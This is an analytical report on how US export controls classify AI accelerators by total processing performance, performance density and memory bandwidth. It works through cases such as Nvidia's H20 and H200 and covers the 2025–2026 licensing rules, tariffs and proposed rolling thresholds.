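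The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Apple, Cerebras, Tesla and Boeing. The list of approved packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor. Applicants must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot apply. Foundries must also complete a vetting form for authorised designers, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or the customer is paying more than the market price.

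Authorised status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and that status ends 180 days after it applies.

In November 2026, BIS gave designers in places where advanced AI chips require a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that the change sharply reduced the fast track through approved packaging companies. It was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through shell companies in third countries, and it also affects Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms.

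The process test covers far more than AI chips. New phone, laptop and game-console processors are all made on processes below 16 nanometres, so a foundry has to presume that they are controlled until someone attests that they aren't. Phone processors usually have few enough transistors to overcome this presumption, but some laptop chips, such as Apple's M3 Max with 92 billion, have too many. As an approved designer, Apple can attest to the chip's performance instead, but an unlisted start-up with a similar chip would have more difficulty.

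The transistor limit also misses some AI chips. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but Google's TPU v4, which falls under 3A090.a, has only 22 billion transistors. The quick estimate from die area would probably put a chip like this above the limit, since it gives about 55 billion transistors for a 600 mm² die at 7 nanometres, but an estimate from the design file would put it below. The foundry would then no longer have to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, although legally it still would.

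### What forecasters include

Epoch AI's datasets differ in which devices they include. Its *Machine Learning Hardware* dataset lists the specifications of more than 180 accelerators. Epoch AI started with the chips that developers had used to train the models in its database of notable AI models, then added others that are "clearly manufactured for ML", judging by their descriptions, the number formats they support, or other chips in the same family.

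A criterion based on past use can bring in products not designed for AI. The GTX 580, a gaming card, qualifies because AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the current wave of AI, was trained on two of them. The criterion also misses chips whose use developers don't disclose. Adding chips made for machine learning fills much of that gap, though "same family" is a loose term, since Nvidia's gaming and data-centre cards often share a design. Including too many chips does little harm here, because the database describes chip models and an extra row doesn't change any total.

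Epoch AI's sales count covers the flagship AI chips of six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming GPUs, although Epoch AI notes that some AI practitioners use the gaming GPUs. An earlier version of the documentation, by You and colleagues, covered the same designers except Cambricon. Totals from the two versions therefore differ slightly in scope, and adding a designer raises the total even without any new chips. Epoch AI says that the original five accounted for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

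Epoch AI uses Nvidia's accounts to determine which of the company's devices count. It starts with the revenue of the "Data Center" division and divides the computing part by estimated chip prices. Like the export rule's test of intended market, this method depends on how the seller classifies its products. A gaming card bought for a data centre counts as gaming revenue, so the estimate omits it. Nvidia's computing revenue also includes some software and cloud services, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of it.

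Epoch AI excludes Nvidia's car chips from its sales count regardless of their performance, whereas export controls exempt a chip for self-driving cars from 3A090 only if its TPP is below 4,800.

### Hard cases

The table applies these rules to six products. TPP values come from the makers' published rates or, for the Xeon, from its core count and clock speed. The column for Epoch AI's hardware database is based on the database's written criteria, not its actual entries.

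| Device | Approximate TPP | 3A090 | Below 30 billion transistors? | Meets hardware database criteria? | In the sales count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 3A090.b | No (76 billion) | Yes | Rounded to zero |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | At least 200,000 | 3A090.a | No (4 trillion) | Yes | No |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 6,000 | 3A090.a | Yes (26.8 billion) | Yes | No |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 4,194 to 6,711 | 3A090.a or 3A090.b | Not published | Unclear | No |
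| Apple A17 Pro | 280 | Outside | Yes (19 billion) | No | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | 4,708 | Exempt | No (76 billion) | Only by use or family | No |

The **L40**, a data-centre card, uses the same die design as the RTX 4090 and has more active cores, but Nvidia publishes much lower AI rates for it. It has a TPP of 2,896 and a density of about 4.8, so it falls under 3A090.b and qualifies for the notified exception. It would be exempt if Nvidia sold it only to gamers.

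Epoch AI treats sales of the L40 as zero because little information about them is available, and its model assigns the revenue to other chips, mainly the H100. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, which would be counted as 65,000–98,000 H100s at Epoch AI's average H100 price of about $30,700 for that year. An L40 has about 18% of the H100's dense 8-bit rate, so the substitution overstates total computing power if L40s sold for more than about $5,600 each and understates it if they sold for less.

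**Wafer-scale processors.** The Cerebras WSE-3 is a single 46,225 mm² piece of silicon, made by leaving the wafer whole instead of cutting it into ordinary dies. Its area is more than 50 times that of an H100 die. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, but does not specify with this headline figure whether the rate is dense. Even if the dense rate were only a tenth of that, the TPP would be 200,000, far above the export-control threshold.

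Counting the WSE-3 is harder because an inventory of chips would record it as one device, although its advertised rate equals that of about 126 H100s, or about 13 if the true dense rate is a tenth as high. The sales count omits the WSE-3 because Cerebras is not one of the six designers it covers.

**Chips with only on-chip memory.** Groq's first LPU (language processing unit) has no HBM or other external DRAM and stores data in 230 MB of fast memory on the die. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need more than 300 of these chips just to hold its weights, but many linked together can produce text very quickly. Each chip's dense 8-bit rate of 750 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of 6,000.

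The foundry rule can miss designs like this. The LPU is made on a 14-nanometre process, so the presumption applies, but its 26.8 billion transistors are below the limit. An unknown designer with a similar chip could pass the transistor test even though the chip is 25% over the TPP limit. The higher limits for packages without HBM will widen this gap, since they in effect treat missing HBM as a sign that a chip is not for AI.

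**CPUs with matrix units.** Recent Intel server processors have a unit in each core for matrix multiplication, which can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per tick of the clock. The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores and a base speed of 2 billion ticks per second:

128 × 2,048 × 2 billion ≈ 524 trillion operations per second.

This gives a TPP of 4,194, which is within 3A090.b unless the logic dies cover more than about 2,600 mm². At 3.2 GHz, the chip's top speed with all cores active, the TPP is 6,711 and the chip would be in 3A090.a. Under the technical notes, TPP is based on the theoretical maximum rate, which favours the higher value. But the notes define that maximum as the highest rate in the maker's literature, and CPU makers often publish core counts and clock speeds instead of a total rate. The exemption for non-data-centre chips would not apply, because this is plainly a server product.

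The written criteria for Epoch AI's hardware database do not mention CPUs, but its field descriptions list "CPU" as a type. If no developer has used the Xeon to train a notable model, its inclusion depends on whether it counts as clearly made for machine learning.

**Phone processors.** The neural engine in Apple's A17 Pro performs 35 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 280 if the rate is for 8-bit numbers. This is far below the 1,600 threshold, and the forecasters' rules also exclude the chip. Including every neural processor would change the count greatly. On paper, 100 million such phones have the same 8-bit arithmetic rate as 1.8 million H100s, but nobody could train a large model across them at a useful speed because the phones have little memory and slow connections.

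About 3.4 RTX 4090D gaming cards match one H100's dense 8-bit rate, and a buyer can put thousands of them in one building. Each card has 24 GB of memory and no NVLink, so training a large model on them would be slow and difficult. They are better suited to running models small enough to fit on one card or a few.

Entry 3A090 applies to each chip individually, so exempt cards remain exempt regardless of quantity. The November 2026 restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies does not change this. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers items classified under 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs, which do not include exempt gaming cards.

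Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters would include such a pool. Epoch AI accepts any chips that can accelerate AI work with the right infrastructure and software, and applies its performance threshold to the whole site. For clusters built after 2024, the threshold is the theoretical performance of 1,000 H100s, or about 3,360 RTX 4090Ds at 8 bits. The cards must be on one continuous campus, so the same number spread over several cities would not count.

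## Memory bandwidth as a criterion

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, often determines how quickly the chip can run a language model, but neither total processing performance (TPP) nor performance density measures it.

For each token a model generates, the chip has to read the weights and the stored context, a set of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Storing these results avoids recalculating them, but they take up more memory with every token.

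### Operations per byte

Two ratios show whether arithmetic or memory is the limit:

- **For the chip:** peak dense operations per second ÷ memory bandwidth in bytes per second
- **For the task:** operations performed ÷ bytes moved to or from memory

Memory bandwidth limits a task's speed when the task performs fewer operations per byte moved than the chip's ratio of peak arithmetic rate to bandwidth, and arithmetic limits it when the task performs more. The shortest possible time for a step is the number of operations divided by the peak rate or the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth, whichever is longer.

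Nvidia's H100 and the H20, a cut-down version made for China, have very different ratios. The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense rate at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Operations per byte at 8 bits | 591 | 74 |

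Suppose a model has 30 billion 8-bit weights (30 GB) and uses all of them for every token, and each user's conversation of about 2,000 tokens takes up another 0.25 GB. Writing one token for one user then takes 2 × 30 billion = 60 billion operations and requires the chip to read 30.25 GB. That is about two operations per byte, far below either chip's ratio of operations to bytes, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of both. At 3,350 GB per second, the H100 needs at least 9.0 milliseconds per token, while the H20 needs at least 7.6.

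When the chip serves several users at once, it reads the weights once for all of them, but the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of users. The table gives the shortest possible times in milliseconds and the limiting factor.

| Step | Operations (trillion) | Data read (GB) | Operations per byte | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token for 1 user | 0.06 | 30.25 | 2 | 9.0 (memory) | 7.6 (memory) |
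| One token each for 32 users | 1.92 | 38 | 51 | 11.3 (memory) | 9.5 (memory) |
| One token each for 128 users | 7.68 | 62 | 124 | 18.5 (memory) | 25.9 (arithmetic) |
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 120 | 30 | 4,000 | 61 (arithmetic) | 405 (arithmetic) |

In this example, the H20 generates text 19% faster than the H100 when there are few users. Arithmetic starts to limit the H20's speed at about 54 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 70. Arithmetic never limits the H100's speed in generating text, because each extra user adds more time reading memory (0.075 milliseconds) than time doing arithmetic (0.03 milliseconds). The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at processing a 2,000-token prompt, because a chip can process all the prompt's tokens together and so reads the weights only once.

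These are best cases and leave out the smaller amount of arithmetic on the stored context, but they show why no single number can rank the two chips. Training resembles reading a prompt, since the chip works on thousands of tokens at a time. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses the same rule of thumb that processing speed usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference (running a trained model). An operator who owns both chips can read prompts on the H100 and write answers on the H20.

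### How the H20 stayed outside 3A090

The H20's TPP is 2,368 at both 8 bits (296 × 8) and 16 bits (148 × 16). It uses the H100's 814 mm² die, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91. The chip fails at least one condition in every branch of entry 3A090 that sets limits on processors.

| Branch | TPP required | Met? | Density required | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | No | None | – |
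| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | Yes | 5.92 or more | No |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | No | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Yes |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | Yes | 3.2 to below 5.92 | No |

The H20 comes closest to the TPP limit of 2,400 in 3A090.b.1, falling 32 (1.3%) below it. Nvidia had samples of the chip within weeks of the October 2023 rule, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023).

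Nvidia made most of the reduction in arithmetic performance by slowing the cores rather than removing them. The H20 has 41% fewer cores than the H100 but 85% less 8-bit arithmetic performance, so each remaining core does AI arithmetic at about a quarter of the original rate. NVLink on the H20 still runs at the H100's 900 GB/s. The 2023 rule had dropped the transfer limit that led Nvidia to slow the H800's links, so Nvidia no longer had a reason to slow them on the H20.

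The H20 has 20% more memory capacity and 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, which is consistent with six stacks of the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of five.

Before the H20 entered mass production, Patel and colleagues estimated that it would be more than 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. Its memory bandwidth is 19% higher, and its larger memory could account for the rest of the estimated gain, because it lets the chip hold more users' conversations at once. The estimate is plausible only when memory limits speed. The H20 is slower with long prompts or many simultaneous users.

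Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024. Epoch AI puts its average price that year at about $12,200, compared with an average of $28,200 across the H100 and H200. At those prices, an H20 buyer got about 2.8 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H100 buyer, but only about a third as much arithmetic. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Together, those chips had the peak arithmetic of 150,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s.

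### The December 2024 control on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled memory as a separate product. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted it to slow China's efforts to make its own accelerators. The rule added a paragraph, 3A090.c, based on memory bandwidth density:

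memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in mm².

The control covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm². BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this. Each stack in an H100 delivers about 670 GB/s and covers roughly 110 mm², for a density of about 6. The A100's older stacks deliver 311 GB/s each, for a density of about 3. A gaming card's memory is well below the limit. The RTX 5090's memory chips each deliver 112 GB/s from a package of about 168 mm², for a density of about 0.7.

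BIS chose bandwidth density rather than bandwidth so that a chip maker could not avoid the control by using more stacks, each smaller and slower. Performance density serves the same purpose for processors. The definition also includes memory that does not follow the standards of JEDEC, the industry's standards body, so a supplier cannot avoid the control with a slightly non-standard design.

If the stack is inside a package, the formula uses the area of the whole package. In principle, a supplier could therefore bring the density of a 670 GB/s stack below 2 by putting it in a package larger than 335 mm². This would be of little use to accelerator makers, who need the stacks as close to the processor as possible.

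Exporters need a licence to send such memory to Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country, or to a company based in one of these places but operating elsewhere. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence unless the recipient is a foreign-owned company operating in one of these places. A licence exception lets companies from the United States and allied countries send memory with a density below 3.3 to packaging sites that such companies own and run, even in China, if they track what they send and get back. On the estimates above, this exception would cover the A100's memory but not the H100's.

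The control does not cover HBM packaged with a processor if processing is the "dominant function" of the package. The product then falls under the ordinary TPP and density limits. A stack attached only to a logic die that acts as its control interface still counts as memory and remains under 3A090.c. BIS did not explain how to decide which function is dominant in less obvious cases.

BIS argued that once memory is part of another product, the controls on that product are sufficient. The H20 was a clear counterexample, because Nvidia needed a licence to sell a Chinese company one stack of HBM but not to sell it an H20 containing six stacks. The million H20s shipped in 2024 contained about 96 million GB of HBM.

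### The April 2025 licence requirement and what followed

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes Nvidia's statement that the requirement also covers any other chips "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It also reports that the government restricted AMD's MI308, a similar chip for the Chinese market.

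The government imposed the requirement by notifying the company, without changing 3A090. One reason it gave was that the chips might be used in supercomputers, which fits the choice of criteria because fast links make it easier to join many chips into one machine. The interconnect criterion also brought back the kind of measure that BIS had dropped in 2023. Nvidia's statement gives no numerical limits or method for combining the two bandwidths, so an outsider could not have used it to classify a new chip.

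Another rule has restricted exports of chips for supercomputers in China since 2022. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports the Institute for Progress's argument that Tencent's use of H20s in a data centre to train a large model very likely broke this rule. If so, Chinese companies found the chip useful for training as well as inference, despite its slow arithmetic.

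Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement took effect. The US government began issuing licences in July and in August announced a plan to take 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China in the quarter ending in late July, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress.

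In December 2025, President Trump said that the government would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, which has the H100's processor die but faster memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made chips eligible for case-by-case review if they fell below set limits on both TPP and total DRAM bandwidth.

Nvidia received licences for small amounts of H200s from February but shipped no chips from its Hopper data-centre family, which includes the H20, H100 and H200, to China in the quarter to 26 April 2026. In the quarter to 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips there under licence, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The reported total does not distinguish between H20s and H200s. Nvidia then stopped shipments without giving a reason and left such sales out of its forecast.

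### The case for a memory criterion

A limit on arithmetic alone lets a chipmaker compensate for slower arithmetic with faster memory. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it generates text faster than the H100 when serving small groups of users. The H100 and H200 also have the same TPP, about 15,800, although the H200 reads memory 43% faster.

Memory bandwidth can also change how newer chips compare. The Institute for Progress calculates that the H200 offers about 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's newer B300 (Blackwell Ultra), but similar memory bandwidth per dollar. A regulator looking only at arithmetic would underestimate how useful the H200 is for inference.

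Memory bandwidth matters more as developers use more computing power to run models. Models that reason at length before answering generate many more tokens. Reinforcement learning also generates tokens during training, because the model writes many attempts and learns from the results.

A memory bandwidth limit would be about as easy to check as a TPP limit, because manufacturers publish bandwidth on datasheets. It would also leave one less thing to dispute, because bandwidth does not depend on number format.

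### Objections

Adding memory bandwidth as a second measure makes the rule more complex, and its effect depends on how the two limits combine. If the rule covers only chips that exceed both limits, a maker can avoid control by staying below either one, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. If exceeding one limit is enough, the rule also covers products with fast memory but modest arithmetic performance. The RTX 5090 gaming card has 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with the A100's 1,555 GB/s. A bandwidth limit low enough to cover the A100 would also cover the RTX 5090, unless the rule exempted consumer products.

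A formula could combine arithmetic and bandwidth into one score, but someone would have to choose the weights. Depending on the weights, the H100 in the example above ranges from 16% slower than the H20 to 6.7 times as fast. Indices based on particular workloads have the same problem.

Designs that keep data on the processor die are harder to cover. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes total DRAM bandwidth as the aggregate bandwidth between the chip and its dynamic random access memory. Memory built into the processor die is static, not dynamic, so it would not count. Groq's first LPU would score zero because it has no DRAM, although it reads its on-chip memory at up to 80,000 GB/s, 20 times the H20's rate.

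The Groq LPU's TPP of 6,000 already puts it in 3A090.a, but a maker could design a chip around both the TPP and performance density limits. On-chip memory takes up die area, which lowers performance density. If Groq had kept the LPU's 725 mm² die and memory but cut its arithmetic throughput to 38% of the actual level, the TPP would be 2,280 and the performance density 3.1, and the chip would be outside 3A090. The main obstacle would be memory capacity. Each chip holds only 230 MB, so a buyer would need at least 130 of them for the 30 GB model above.

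Makers would also design chips to fit any new limit, but the limit could still leave buyers with slower chips. After the April 2025 requirement, TrendForce expected Nvidia to release a reduced version of its RTX PRO 6000 for China, with GDDR7, the type of memory in gaming cards, instead of HBM. Even the full RTX PRO 6000 has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, less than half the H20's, so a Chinese buyer would have got a chip much slower than the H20 at generating text. A buyer could make up some of the difference by spreading a model over more cards, but this would add traffic between them.

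Software can also weaken a fixed limit. Hopper chips cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, but they can store weights at 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits for the arithmetic. In the one-user example, this would halve the size of the weights and nearly double the H20's speed. Arithmetic limits have a similar weakness, because developers also find ways to get the same result with fewer operations.

Only some US rules now take memory into account. The November 2026 restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies counts only combined TPP, and the H20 is outside the entries that Morrison Foerster lists as covered. On the firm's reading, a foreign data centre could rent any number of H20s to a Chinese company without reaching the limit. Nvidia sold some of its leftover H20s outside China in 2025.

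## How performance thresholds are set and revised

Regulators can set a performance threshold at a fixed number and raise it from time to time, base it on particular products, or tie it to a reference that changes over time, such as the best chip China can make.

### Fixed limits: MTOPS and weighted teraflops

Before 2022, US export controls on computing power applied mainly to whole computers. Composite theoretical performance (CTP), which the United States and its allies adopted in the early 1990s, rated a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For a single processor,

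CTP = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96),

where R is the peak rate in millions of operations per second and the word length is in bits. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation counted as half. Total processing performance (TPP) is harsher on short numbers, since it gives a 16-bit operation only a quarter of the weight of a 64-bit one. Each extra processor in a computer added at most 75% of its own score.

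Adjusted peak performance (APP) replaced CTP in 2006. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT):

APP = the sum of W × R over all processors,

where R is the peak rate in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, a type common in older supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others.

The table shows the limits above which exports to China generally needed an individual licence. The MTOPS figures are for civilian buyers, and their dates are announcement dates.

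| Date | CTP limit (MTOPS) | Date | APP limit (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2006 | 0.75 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2011 | 1.5 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2012 | 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2014 | 8 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 2015 | 12.5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2016 | 16 |
| – | – | 2018 | 29 |

The CTP limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, and the APP limit 39-fold in twelve. Officials had to keep raising them because ordinary computers improved exponentially. If performance doubles every two years, common servers will reach a limit set at four times their current speed in four years. The Intel Xeon 6980P, a current server processor, performs about 8.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second at its base speed. This gives it an APP of 2.5 WT, more than three times the limit that applied to a whole computer in 2006.

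Legal delays made this worse. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia and dozens of other countries. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded that limit, and Apple advertised the fact. President Clinton had already announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law delayed the increase by six months.

A fixed limit is predictable, so exporters can plan around it, but officials have no good time to raise it. The rule covers office equipment if they wait, while buyers eventually get the performance it was meant to deny them if officials raise it as the market advances. Buyers could also avoid both limits by importing several smaller computers and linking them.

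A fixed limit can also stay in force after its measure has stopped serving its purpose. APP counts only operations of 64 bits or more, which excludes nearly all neural-network arithmetic. Nvidia's H800 performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so its APP is at most 0.9 WT. That is a small fraction of the 2018 limit, even though the chip's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit in entry 3A090.

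### Limits drawn around a product

The 2022 limits for AI chips closely match the A100, which only just met both. Such a limit is clear for the product officials have in mind but can be less suitable for the next one. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card went on sale in the same month as the rule with a TPP of 5,285, so the best consumer hardware already exceeded the arithmetic limit.

In January 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to buyers in China and Macau, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names the products it was meant to admit to this review, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Both are still in 3A090.a and need a licence.

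The US tariff of the same month has narrower criteria. As White & Case set them out, the 25% duty applies to chips in either of two windows:

- **Lower window:** TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with total DRAM bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s.
- **Upper window:** TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with total DRAM bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s.

The table checks five chips against both rules, using the makers' published dense rates and bandwidths.

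| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both BIS limits? | Tariff window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | Neither |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Lower |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | Yes | Neither |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Upper |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 8,000 | No | Neither |

AMD's MI325X is only 81 points, or 0.4%, below the BIS limit on TPP, while the H200 is 25% below it. BIS therefore seems to have based the limit on the MI325X. The tariff fits these two chips even more closely, since it does not cover the MI300X, which has the same arithmetic performance as the MI325X but slightly slower memory.

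These windows are so narrow that small changes to a chip's specifications can take it out of them. AMD could take the MI325X out of the upper window by slowing its arithmetic by 0.6%, and the chip would still qualify for case-by-case review. Nvidia would have to cut the H200's memory bandwidth by 6% to take it out. BIS would find out, because applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, but neither rule forbids the change.

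The BIS rule requires testing in the United States, and case-by-case review covers only exports from there. Nvidia therefore has to import chips made in Taiwan before it can send them to China, which triggers the duty. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but White & Case notes that this one allows no refund. The duty thus works as a charge on exports, and it matches the 25% share of sales that President Trump had said the government would take. Chips that stay in the country are mostly exempt, under exceptions for data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and public bodies.

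### Conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth to include memory both inside the package, such as high-bandwidth memory, and outside it, such as the GDDR memory on gaming cards. If a chip reaches some of its memory over an interconnect, the maker can count that traffic towards interconnect bandwidth instead, but must include it in one of the two figures.

The rule requires applicants to report interconnect bandwidth but does not limit it. In principle, a maker could stay below the 6,500 GB/s memory bandwidth threshold by moving some memory behind an interconnect link. This gap is modest because links are usually slower than direct connections to memory, and the licensing officer would see the reported interconnect bandwidth.

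Exporters can normally classify a chip from its datasheet. Under this rule, an independent laboratory must test a sample that it selects from every shipment to confirm that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. Testing could catch a chip that is faster than its maker states, which a rule based on datasheets cannot do. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time.

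The rule also caps shipments at 50% of American sales, measured in units shipped according to the preamble but in total TPP according to the regulation. The regulation counts TPP from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. The two measures give the same limit for a single chip model, but can differ if one calculation covers several models. Suppose Americans have bought 100,000 chips with a TPP of 4,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 16,000. A combined cap on units would allow exports of up to 100,000 of the faster chip, while a combined cap on TPP would allow only 62,500.

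The cap also discourages a familiar kind of evasion, in which a company designs a chip for China that falls below the limits. Each of Blackwell Ultra's two dies has a TPP of 30,000 because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic. If Nvidia sold one die by itself and slowed its 4-bit mode, the TPP would be 20,000 and the memory bandwidth 4,000 GB/s, both below the limits. But the cap is half of a chip's American sales, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China. The rule's summary also restricts the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, though the regulation does not repeat this condition.

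Applicants must also show that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer screens its remote users. A Chinese company can qualify for a data centre in China, but BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for one abroad.

### The dispute over the H200

BIS gave mainly strategic reasons for the change. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". In the rule, BIS presents its conditions as a way to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States, but does not explain why 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s are the right limits for this purpose.

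A month before the rule, the Institute for Progress had published estimates of what H200 sales would do:

- The H200 has almost six times the processing performance of the H20, the most capable Nvidia chip then approved for China.
- It has about 32% more processing performance and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time. Huawei did not plan to match it until late 2027 at the earliest.
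- Chinese developers could use it to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money.
- With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this to between 6.7 and about 1.2 times.

The institute also argued that the sales would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips, since Chinese factories could not meet demand. This is its main disagreement with BIS. If Chinese buyers would otherwise have bought domestic chips, exports would help American companies with little strategic harm.

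The estimate of 1.2 assumes unlimited sales and high Chinese demand, and the institute made it before BIS announced the 50% cap. Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia's reported $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would amount to about 85,000 H200s at $28,200 each, the average price of Nvidia's H100s and H200s in 2024. That is about 4% of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies China had at the end of 2025. The small total is weak evidence that the limits reduced sales, because Chinese import policy and Nvidia's own decisions also held sales down.

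BIS appears to have left both limits unchanged through November 2026. Members of Congress, meanwhile, were working on limits of their own.

### Limits tied to a moving reference

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. American companies could sell China chips that were only slightly better than those it could make in volume, with a separate cap on the country's total computing power. One way to write this as a formula is:

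limit = TPP of the best chip China makes in volume × (1 + permitted margin).

The Institute for Progress's comparison implies that the Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000. A limit 10% above that would be about 13,200, which would still be much looser than 3A090, since it would allow American chips with 2.7 times the TPP at which 3A090.a applies. It would exclude the H200, which would need a margin of 32%.

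The limit depends heavily on how officials interpret "in volume". The institute estimated that China's output of AI chips would be only 1–4% of American production in 2025. An official who thought this was too little to count as "in volume" could choose an older Huawei chip as the reference, which would make the limit much lower.

A rolling limit does not go out of date as the MTOPS limits did, because it rises when Chinese chips improve. If Huawei matched the H200 in late 2027, the H200 would become exportable without a new rule. But exporters, who order chips from factories many months ahead, could not be sure of next year's limit. Chinese companies could also influence it. Huawei might raise the limit by advertising a fast chip that it can make only in small numbers, or conceal its progress to keep the limit low and American competitors out.

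A limit on each chip's performance also doesn't restrict how many chips China can import. China is short of chips largely because it can't produce enough of them, so unlimited imports of chips no better than the 910C could still multiply its computing power. Moolenaar's separate cap on total computing power addresses this.

Officials would need regular, detailed intelligence on Chinese chips to apply such a limit. A June 2026 amendment proposed in the US House of Representatives (2026) would require an assessment of chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, covering TPP, memory capacity and bandwidth, die size, and assumptions about cost and yield (the share of dies that work). The assessment could supply the reference for a rolling threshold, though these items do not set an export limit.

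### The GAIN AI Act

The main bills before Congress use fixed numbers. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The September 2025 text in the Congressional Record (2025) also declared a policy of denying export licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. That policy would have ruled out licences for the H200 and MI325X.

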